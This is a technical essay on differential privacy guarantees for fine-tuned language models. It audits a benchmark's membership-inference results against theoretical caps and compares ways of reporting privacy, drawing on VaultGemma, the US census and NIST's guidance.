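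Finally, the researchers judged that ε = 8 leaves sensitive data at significant practical risk, and recommended values of about 0.1 or less.

### Comparing the results with the cap

At ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, no valid membership test should have an expected AUC above 0.525. Marek and colleagues do not compare their results with this cap, but their tables include the AUCs needed to do so. For Pythia 1B at ε = 0.1, the shadow-model attack exceeds the cap in 20 of the 24 combinations of dataset and fine-tuning method, but in none when the pre-trained model is used as the reference. The next table gives four examples, all with full fine-tuning.

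| Model and data | Shadow model, ε = 8 | Shadow model, ε = 0.1 | Pre-trained reference, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, GitHub | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 1B, BookCorpus2 (validation) | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 1B, SAMSum | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Pythia 1.4B, GermanWiki | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

If the test were valid, an AUC of 0.80 would require a true ε of at least ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, and an AUC of 0.90 would require at least 2.20. The ε = 8 results don't contradict the guarantee, because the AUC cap at that ε is 0.9997.

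The paper doesn't state δ, but no sensible value could explain the excess. Under an (ε, δ) guarantee,

largest AUC = 1 − (1 − δ)² / (1 + e^ε).

At ε = 0.1, an AUC of 0.80 would require a δ of about 0.35, and an AUC of 0.90 about 0.54. Chance is also an implausible explanation. Even with only 100 members and 100 non-members assigned at random, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.04, so 0.80 is more than six standard errors above the cap.

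### Why similar pre-training data cannot raise the cap

The fine-tuning ε compares two runs that start from the same pre-trained weights, so its cap on leakage holds whatever those weights contain. Similarity to the pre-training data may therefore affect how far below the cap an attack falls, but it cannot take a valid attack above it. Marek and colleagues, however, present their results as evidence that overlap and similarity between the pre-training and fine-tuning data can undermine differential privacy.

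To help separate these cases, the paper proposes that future audits use a membership game with two coin flips. The first decides whether a record goes into the pre-training data, and the second whether it goes into the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning ε limits only what an attacker can learn about the second flip. If the attacker had to distinguish records used in both stages from records used in neither, an AUC of 0.80 at ε = 0.1 would not violate the guarantee. The benchmark's tables, however, concern only the second flip. The GitHub result also comes from held-out text, so direct overlap with the pre-training data should not explain it.

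An attack result that exceeds the cap by more than chance allows therefore means that either the training did not satisfy the stated guarantee or the test was invalid, because a valid guarantee also holds in practice. For shuffled training, audits with randomly assigned targets showed that the guarantee was wrong. The benchmark does not provide enough evidence to tell whether the guarantee or the test is wrong here.

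### Could the shadow model reveal membership?

The shadow model is an obvious possible cause of the excess, because replacing it with the pre-trained model brings every Pythia 1B score at ε = 0.1 back under the cap. Scores normally fall somewhat after such a change. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) found that attacks with a reference model are "highly fragile" to the choice of that model's training data. But a better reference only helps the attacker interpret the evidence in the target model, and ε limits that evidence. To push a score above the cap, the shadow model itself would have to contribute information about membership.

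A shadow model can push measured leakage above the reported bound if it was trained on the test's non-members. Suppose the target model has learned nothing from fine-tuning and has a loss of 2.0 on both a member and a non-member. A shadow model trained on the non-member might have a loss of 2.0 on the member and 1.5 on the non-member. Dividing the target's loss by the shadow's gives 1.0 for the member and 1.33 for the non-member. The attack can therefore tell them apart, although the target model contains no information about either.

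Marek and colleagues write that they trained the shadow model "on a different split of the same fine-tuning data" and that their attacker has "an exact understanding of the data split". Both phrases are compatible with this flaw, but neither establishes that the shadow model's training records were used as non-members.

The flaw also could not explain the scores by itself if the shadow model had the same ε as the target. Moving one record from the target's training data to the shadow's changes each dataset by one record, so the two models together have an ε of 0.2, and the largest possible AUC is 0.55. If another record has to move the other way to keep both datasets the same size, the total ε is 0.4 and the largest possible AUC is 0.60. Scores of 0.80 and 0.90 would require a shadow model with much weaker privacy, or some other fault as well.

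As a simple control, the researchers could run the same attack on the pre-trained model. That model has not been fine-tuned on anyone's records, so an AUC well above 0.5 would have to come from the shadow model or from differences in the data. They could then train a new shadow model on a third set of records, with none of the members or non-members in the test, and check whether the original result holds.

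### Differences between members and non-members

Many published membership tests for language models fail because their members and non-members are different kinds of text. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) examined eight evaluation datasets and found that "blind" attacks, which never look at a trained model, beat the best published membership attacks on them. Researchers had typically taken members from sources known or suspected to be in a model's training data, then tried to find similar text for the non-members. In one dataset based on Wikipedia, the two groups came from different periods. Blind attacks worked even on datasets whose creators had tried to remove such differences.

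*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It takes a model saved partway through training and treats text used before that point as members and text used after it as non-members, so both groups come from the same distribution. The test is possible for any open model with public training data and saved intermediate versions. Anyone who controls the fine-tuning can create comparable groups more easily by flipping a coin for each record to decide whether to train on it.

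The benchmark contains some evidence that the groups differ. Another of its attacks, Min-K%, scores a text using only its least probable tokens, without a reference model. Against the larger GPT-Neo, fine-tuned with LoRA on Enron emails, its AUC was 0.57 without differential privacy, at ε = 8 and at ε = 0.1. That is above the cap for ε = 0.1, and because the score did not change with the amount of noise added in training, it probably reflects the emails more than the model. On the GitHub data, however, Min-K% scored only 0.52 against the fully fine-tuned Pythia 1B, so an obvious difference of this kind does not account for the 0.80, though a shadow model might still detect a subtler one.

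The choice of privacy unit could have a similar effect. If the researchers kept whole documents together when they divided the data, the chunks of one file would all be members or all be non-members. The attack would then test for the whole file, while ε = 0.1 covers one chunk. Fourteen chunks, which hold only about 3,600 tokens, have a joint ε of 1.4, enough to allow an AUC of 0.80. This is less likely to explain the excess on SAMSum, where most chats are short.

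The researchers could check for differences in the text by training a classifier that never uses the fine-tuned model, as Cebere and colleagues do in their audits. A separate coin flip for every chunk would rule out both problems.

### Settings chosen with the answers known

For RMIA and Min-K%, Marek and colleagues search over the attack's settings and report the best AUC. This can inflate the result, just as trying several cut-offs inflates an audit's bound, and may explain why none of the near-random RMIA scores for Pythia 1B falls below 0.50. The inflation appears to be small, though, because the same kind of selection never raised the AUC of the version with the pre-trained reference above 0.52 at ε = 0.1. Choosing the settings on half of the records and reporting the AUC on the other half would remove the inflation.

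### Faulty accounting or code

The stated ε might also be wrong. The researchers don't report the noise multiplier, sampling method or privacy accountant, so readers cannot recalculate ε. They may have shuffled the data but assumed Poisson sampling when calculating ε. That mismatch alone seems unlikely to produce an AUC of 0.80 on ordinary records, because the audits that exposed the problem relied on attackers who controlled other records' gradients.

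Marek and colleagues also searched over ten learning rates, ten training lengths and five batch sizes, but they don't mention any privacy loss from the search. In the worst case, 14 runs with ε = 0.1 each could allow a membership attack to reach an AUC of 0.80, although measured leakage from tuning has been much smaller than the theoretical maximum. Publishing the settings of every run would let others check both the sampling and the total privacy loss.

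A bug in the training code could have weakened the noise, but the validation losses suggest that the noise had a large effect. At ε = 0.1, all 24 versions of Pythia 1B had a higher loss on their fine-tuning task than the pre-trained model did. On GitHub code, for example, full fine-tuning raised the loss from 1.539 to 1.577.

In canary tests of full fine-tuning, Marek and colleagues measured more memorisation at a lower ε, although stronger privacy should reduce it. They added a string of artificial tokens to the start of 1% of the training texts, then ranked the true string against 256 alternatives by the model's loss, without using a shadow model. They converted the rank to a score called exposure, which averages about 1.44 for a model that has memorised nothing and reaches 8 when the true string comes first. For full fine-tuning on the Pile datasets, with strings of random tokens, the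 average exposure was 1.56 at ε = 8 and 3.74 at ε = 0.1. With LoRA, the average was 1.54 at both values.

The canaries in each dataset drew on the same ten tokens, so a guarantee for one chunk does not strictly limit what the whole group reveals. The higher exposure could also come from a mislabelled result or an unlucky choice of canaries. In the paper's text, exposure at ε = 0.1 is around 1.44, which does not match these entries. An audit with independent canaries, each included or left out by a coin flip, would show whether the fully fine-tuned models broke their guarantee.

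### Which conclusions survive

The most likely cause is a problem with the shadow model or the data split, given the contrast between the two reference models, but the exposure scores don't rule out a fault in training. The paper doesn't link to code that would settle the question.

Whatever the cause, the shadow-model scores at ε = 8 need the same checks because they come from the same procedure, even though they are below the cap. Doubt about this benchmark's scores also weakens the earlier comparison between strong and weak attacks, which used them. The version with the pre-trained reference gives more modest support for two of the researchers' conclusions. For Pythia 1B at ε = 8, its AUC averaged 0.55 on the Pile datasets and 0.51 on the others, so data similar to the pre-training data may leak slightly more. On the Pile datasets, it averaged 0.52 against LoRA and 0.55 against full fine-tuning.

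The recommendation to use an ε of about 0.1 has much less support. The attack with the pre-trained reference did little better than guessing at ε = 8, while the shadow-model attack still had a reported AUC of 0.80 at ε = 0.1. A developer who followed the advice with these settings would also have gained nothing from fine-tuning, since the pre-trained Pythia 1B had a lower loss than the fine-tuned model on all six datasets.

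## How guarantees are reported and what should replace a lone epsilon

The benchmark's scores at ε = 0.1 are hard to explain partly because readers don't know δ, the noise multiplier or the sampling method. Google published all three for VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights. Google pre-trained the model with DP-SGD on 13 trillion tokens rather than fine-tuning it, so the guarantee covers the web pages, code and scientific articles in that dataset. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives the following details.

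| Item | Published value |
|---|---|
| Privacy unit | A sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Neighbouring datasets | A blank takes the place of one sequence |
| Guarantee | ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Noise multiplier | 0.614 |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 |
| Sampler | Poisson sampling with padding and a maximum batch size |
| Accountant | Google's numerical accountant |

### Checking VaultGemma's guarantee

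An outsider can check some of these figures against each other. The software processed four sequences at a time on each of 2,048 chips and combined 64 rounds into one update, which implies a maximum batch size of 524,288. That is almost nine standard deviations above the average batch size, so batches hardly ever exceed the maximum. By the formula in *Scalable DP-SGD*, discarding the excess records adds only about 1% to δ.

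The main missing figure is the exact number of sequences in the dataset, which readers need to calculate the sampling rate, q, for the privacy accounting. If 13 trillion tokens fill 12.7 billion sequences, q is about 1 in 24,500. By the same estimate, δ is slightly above 1/n, so the (ε, δ) pair alone would allow a program that publishes a whole sequence. Readers can rule that out only because Google also disclosed the training method and the amount of noise.

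The pair also makes ordinary leakage look worse than it is. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, ε = 2 allows a true positive rate (TPR) of up to 7.4%. With these settings, the approximation used earlier gives μ ≈ 0.05, which allows only about 1.1%. The approximation should be fairly accurate at this FPR, where no single step dominates the privacy loss, but it fails for very rare outcomes, and here it would put ε at about 0.3 instead of 2.0.

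Google also tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training text. The researchers took about a million passages, prompted the model with 50 tokens from each, and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. They counted exact matches and near matches, in which up to 10% of the text differed. They found none for VaultGemma, but some for every Gemma model trained without differential privacy. This test measures extraction, and the researchers do not report running a membership attack. VaultGemma is a weaker model, roughly comparable to non-private models from five years earlier, which may account for part of the difference.

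The guarantee has limits that a reader could easily miss. Some documents appear in the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. If each copy fits in one sequence, the general formula for groups gives the document ε = 14 and δ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵. One person's writing could fill many more sequences. The guarantee also excludes the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and which Google built without differential privacy. Google used many trial runs to help choose the batch size and training length, but *VaultGemma* doesn't say what data those runs used or add any privacy loss for them.

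### What deployed systems disclose

Much less information is often available about deployed systems. Nanayakkara and colleagues note that organisations describe their systems in papers, blog posts and talks, each with its own conventions and level of detail.

A single ε can leave out how privacy loss adds up over time. Apple's first deployment of differential privacy added noise to data on people's own devices. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) reports that Apple advertised an ε of 1, but its system allowed 16 per day, which by simple addition comes to 80 after five days. To check the advertised figure, an outsider would have needed to know how often each device sent data and whether the privacy budget reset.

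In on-device training, the guarantee also depends on whom it protects against. Suppose 10,000 phones each add noise to a gradient before sending it to a server. Cyffers explains that if each phone's guarantee against the server is ε, the guarantee against someone who sees only the combined result is about ε/√n, where n is the number of phones. An ε of 100 against the server could be an ε of 1 against everyone else, with the same noise and software, so a company that reports only the second figure is asking people to trust its server.

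A fine-tuning service that publishes only ε and δ gives outsiders too little information to check its guarantee. For example, they cannot tell whether the code shuffled the data, and shuffling raised the clinic's provable ε from 4.4 to 32.

### Reporting μ

Gomez and colleagues would make μ the main number. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Compute the full trade-off curve with a numerical accountant.
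2. Find the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve never understates the possible leakage.
3. Measure the gap between the two curves using the Δ-divergence.

They call this gap the regret. For the image classifier with σ = 9.4, it is 0.10% for μ and 21.70% for the (ε, δ) pair at δ = 10⁻⁵. This means that, for some prior belief about membership, the pair would make the best possible attacker's chance of error look almost 22 percentage points lower than it is. Publishing the whole set of Rényi divergences would reduce the regret only to 20.80%.

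If the regret is below 1%, Gomez and colleagues would treat μ as a practically complete description. They prove that μ then overstates the largest gap between TPR and FPR by at most 2 percentage points. If the regret is higher, the developer would publish the tightest guarantee available, such as a table of points on the curve, along with ε at a fixed δ.

VaultGemma's noise multiplier is well below 2, outside the range where μ has been found to fit reliably. If the published (ε, δ) pair is tight, any valid μ must be at least 0.33 to cover the rare outcomes that determine ε. A μ of 0.33 allows a TPR of up to 2.3% at an FPR of 1%, compared with 7.4% under the pair alone. The 2.3% bound is much closer to the estimate of 1.1%, but still about twice as high.

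Using μ can also favour one kind of noise over another. Terada and colleagues calculate it for the two procedures compared earlier, one of which adds Laplace noise and the other Gaussian noise of the same variance. The smallest valid μ is 1.03 for Laplace and 0.71 for Gaussian, so the Gaussian procedure looks more private. The Laplace procedure looks more private when the two are compared by their (ε, δ) pairs, but neither is more private at every FPR.

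A single number is also easy to misreport. Gomez and colleagues give μ = 1.57 for the image classifier in their text, but list the same model under μ = 1.3 in a table that restates published results. At an FPR of 10%, μ = 1.57 allows a TPR of up to 61%, while μ = 1.3 allows only 51%. A reader could catch the error by recalculating μ from the noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps, which are also in the paper.

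### An equivalent epsilon for a chosen error rate

Terada and colleagues propose a number that stays on the familiar scale of ε. The developer chooses an FPR, α, and finds the highest TPR, g, that the full guarantee allows there. The "operationally equivalent ε" is the ε that would allow the same TPR if δ were zero:

ε_α = the larger of ln(g/α) and ln((1 − α)/(1 − g)).

Auditors apply the same formula to measured error rates, but here g comes from the proven guarantee.

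For a procedure with μ = 1, the highest TPR at an FPR of 5% is 25.95%. The first logarithm is ln(0.2595/0.05), or 1.65, and the second is smaller, so the equivalent ε is 1.65. At an FPR of 1%, the equivalent ε is 2.2. The usual ε for the same procedure is 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

Terada and colleagues apply the method to the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 for its redistricting data, which led some people to doubt that the data was well protected. Terada and colleagues found that this figure is the sum of two rounded values, 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing units, each at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Combining the two guarantees before converting them to ε gives 17.44 instead.

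Either figure would allow an almost perfect attack, but the Bureau's underlying guarantee is stricter. It limits the Rényi divergence of every order a to ρa, with ρ ≈ 2.63. Terada and colleagues calculated the TPRs this limit allows. They also estimated the TPRs by treating the Bureau's whole-number noise as ordinary Gaussian noise.

| FPR | Highest TPR from the guarantee | Equivalent ε | TPR from the Gaussian estimate | Equivalent ε |
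|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.8% | 4.25 | 48.7% | 3.89 |
| 5% | 94.7% | 2.94 | 74.2% | 2.70 |
| 10% | 96.2% | 3.18 | 84.4% | 2.13 |

They conclude that 19.61 should not be the main basis for judging the census's privacy protection. That seems right, but even an equivalent ε of 4.25 is not strong protection, because it still allows an attacker to succeed about 70% of the time while making false accusations only 1% of the time. The guarantee also excludes some counts that the Bureau published exactly, such as each state's total population.

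The equivalent ε applies only at the stated FPR, so a procedure with an equivalent ε of 4.25 does not necessarily satisfy differential privacy with ε = 4.25. Equivalent values also don't add across releases. A developer could choose the FPR that gives the smallest value, much as developers can choose a convenient δ. Terada and colleagues suggest reporting the range of values over an interval of FPRs. For the census, the range is 2.93 to 4.25 for FPRs between 1% and 10%. They also suggest publishing the original guarantee and its accounting parameters, so that others can combine that guarantee with those of later releases.

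### Publishing the curve or the attack rates

A developer could publish the whole trade-off curve instead of choosing one number. This keeps all the information and works even when the curve is not Gaussian, but few people outside the field could interpret it. A short list of attack rates is easier to understand, and Kifer and colleagues used one for the census.

The clinic's run that used every conversation in every batch has an exactly Gaussian curve with μ = 1, so it shows how each proposal would report the same protection.

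| Format | What the clinic would report |
|---|---|
| Usual pair | ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
| Gaussian DP | μ = 1 |
| Equivalent ε | 1.4 to 2.2 for FPRs from 10% down to 1% |
| Attack rates | At most 9.2% of members caught at an FPR of 1%, and 39% at an FPR of 10% |
| Full curve | A data file with the highest TPR at every FPR |

The attack rates would probably be most useful to a patient, and the curve to a researcher. Cyffers argues for keeping (ε, δ) as the common format, because other guarantees convert to it and only the order of magnitude matters. On this view, developers should do the accounting with tighter methods and convert the result at the end. This makes sense for a rough comparison, but not for judging the risk of a membership attack. The conversion can make the possible leakage look far worse, as it did for the image classifier.

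Publishing σ, q, the number of steps and the sampling method would make the choice of format less important, because readers could calculate the guarantee in any format themselves. No format would reveal a mistake in the code.

### Whether a large epsilon means anything

A guarantee of ε = 7 allows an attacker who starts with a 10% suspicion that someone is in the data to become more than 99% sure, as the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines explains in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?* Critics of large ε values can fairly say that calling such a guarantee "private" misleads people. Cyffers similarly criticizes "privacy-washing", in which companies use differential privacy to advertise systems that offer little real protection.

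Desfontaines still defends some uses of large ε. In an invented example, a team wants to publish a model trained on hospital visits but finds that it needs ε = 42. Better accounting lowers this to 21 without changing the training. That figure covers all of a person's visits together, while a single visit has ε = 7 and a single diagnosis has ε = 2. Three-quarters of the patients have only one visit, so their ε is 7. The worst case remains 21, but the team now knows whom it affects. The team can then attack the model to see how much a realistic attacker might learn.

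If the results are still unclear, Desfontaines compares the model with what the team would otherwise release. Organisations often use methods such as k-anonymity instead, which makes each person's record look the same as at least k − 1 others. Researchers have repeatedly broken such methods, and an attack that works at k = 20 may also work at k = 30. With differential privacy, the team can respond to a new attack by lowering ε until the guarantee gives useful protection again. This argument is stronger for services than for published models, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

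Cyffers argues that the difficulty of choosing ε is not a real weakness of differential privacy, because privacy risk is hard to estimate with any method and alternatives that avoid the question often have no proof. Too much attention to ε can even make privacy worse, since researchers can lower the number by protecting less, for example by excluding public pre-training data or protecting only the labels in a dataset. Cyffers therefore considers the privacy unit, the scope of the guarantee and the people one has to trust more important than the exact value of ε.

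Cyffers also argues that a large ε can leave real uncertainty when there are many possible answers. Suppose an app reports which of 3,790 emoji a person used, giving the true answer 75% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. Its ε is about 9.3, yet one report in four is false. But most of that uncertainty disappears if the attacker already knows the answer is one of two equally likely emoji. If the app then reports one of them, that one is more than 11,000 times as likely as the other to be true. A membership attacker also has only two possibilities to consider, that a record was in the training data or that it wasn't, so the example gives little reason to accept a large ε against membership attacks.

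The disagreement is partly about what ε is for. An ε of 8 guarantees almost no protection against membership attacks, but it can still help compare how much noise a developer used in different versions of the same system. Attacks on models with this ε also often do poorly. Publishing an audit alongside the formal bound would keep the proven limit separate from the evidence from attacks. For example, a developer could report ε = 8 with an audited lower bound of 1, and state what the auditor could see.

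### NIST's guidance and the deployment registry

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on judging such claims, first as a public draft in December 2023 and then in a final version (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The guidance gives the example of a software vendor that promises to make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database.

The draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) warns that two guarantees with the same ε are not directly comparable if their δ values differ. Even with the same δ, they are not comparable if one protects a single event and the other protects a person. The draft also advises developers to use existing software libraries where possible, and notes that a breach of the raw data would defeat the guarantee. Near and Darais describe the draft as a first step towards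 a standard that could support certification. According to Terada and colleagues, the final guidance recognises that a single (ε, δ) pair can greatly overstate the possible success of attacks, but also that full curves are harder to interpret and compare.

In September 2025, NIST proposed hosting a public registry of differential privacy deployments. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Howarth, Altman and colleagues, 2025) sets out three levels of disclosure.

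| Tier | Information |
|---|---|
| 1 | Who released the product, what it is and its intended use |
| 2 | Also the privacy unit, the parameters, the type of guarantee and whether there will be repeated releases |
| 3 | Also the exact neighbouring datasets, trust assumptions, accounting, data cleaning, tuning, software and reasons for these choices |

The tiers measure openness rather than privacy, so a system with a very weak guarantee could reach tier 3. A tier 2 entry could still lack the noise multiplier and sampling method needed to check its ε. The proposed form has a field for how the developer combined privacy losses, but separate fields for the sampling method and audit results would also be useful for models trained with DP-SGD.

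The registry would also depend on volunteers. Nanayakkara and colleagues built a prototype with 21 deployments and showed it to 16 practitioners. The practitioners liked the idea but worried about the work and risk of making their choices public. OpenDP's *Deployments Registry* is already online.

### What a checkable statement contains

For a fine-tuned model, a statement needs to include the following information.

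1. The privacy unit, the number of units one person or document can fill, and the type of neighbouring dataset.
2. Both ε and δ, preferably with the trade-off curve or a μ that fits it well.
3. The noise multiplier, number of records, expected batch size and number of steps.
4. The sampling method in the code and the one assumed in the accounting.
5. The privacy accountant and software versions.
6. Any data cleaning, tuning or earlier release that used the private data, and its privacy cost.
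7. What the developer releases, and whom people must trust with the raw data or gradients.
8. The training code and any audit results, including how the auditor chose members and non-members.

The benchmark by Marek and colleagues reports the privacy unit (item 1) and ε (item 2), but little of items 3 to 6. Its attack results come without the code or a clear account of members and non-members (item 8). Anyone could recalculate ε in seconds with items 3 to 5. With item 8, other researchers could repeat the tests and determine whether the excess leakage at ε = 0.1 came from the training or from the attack.
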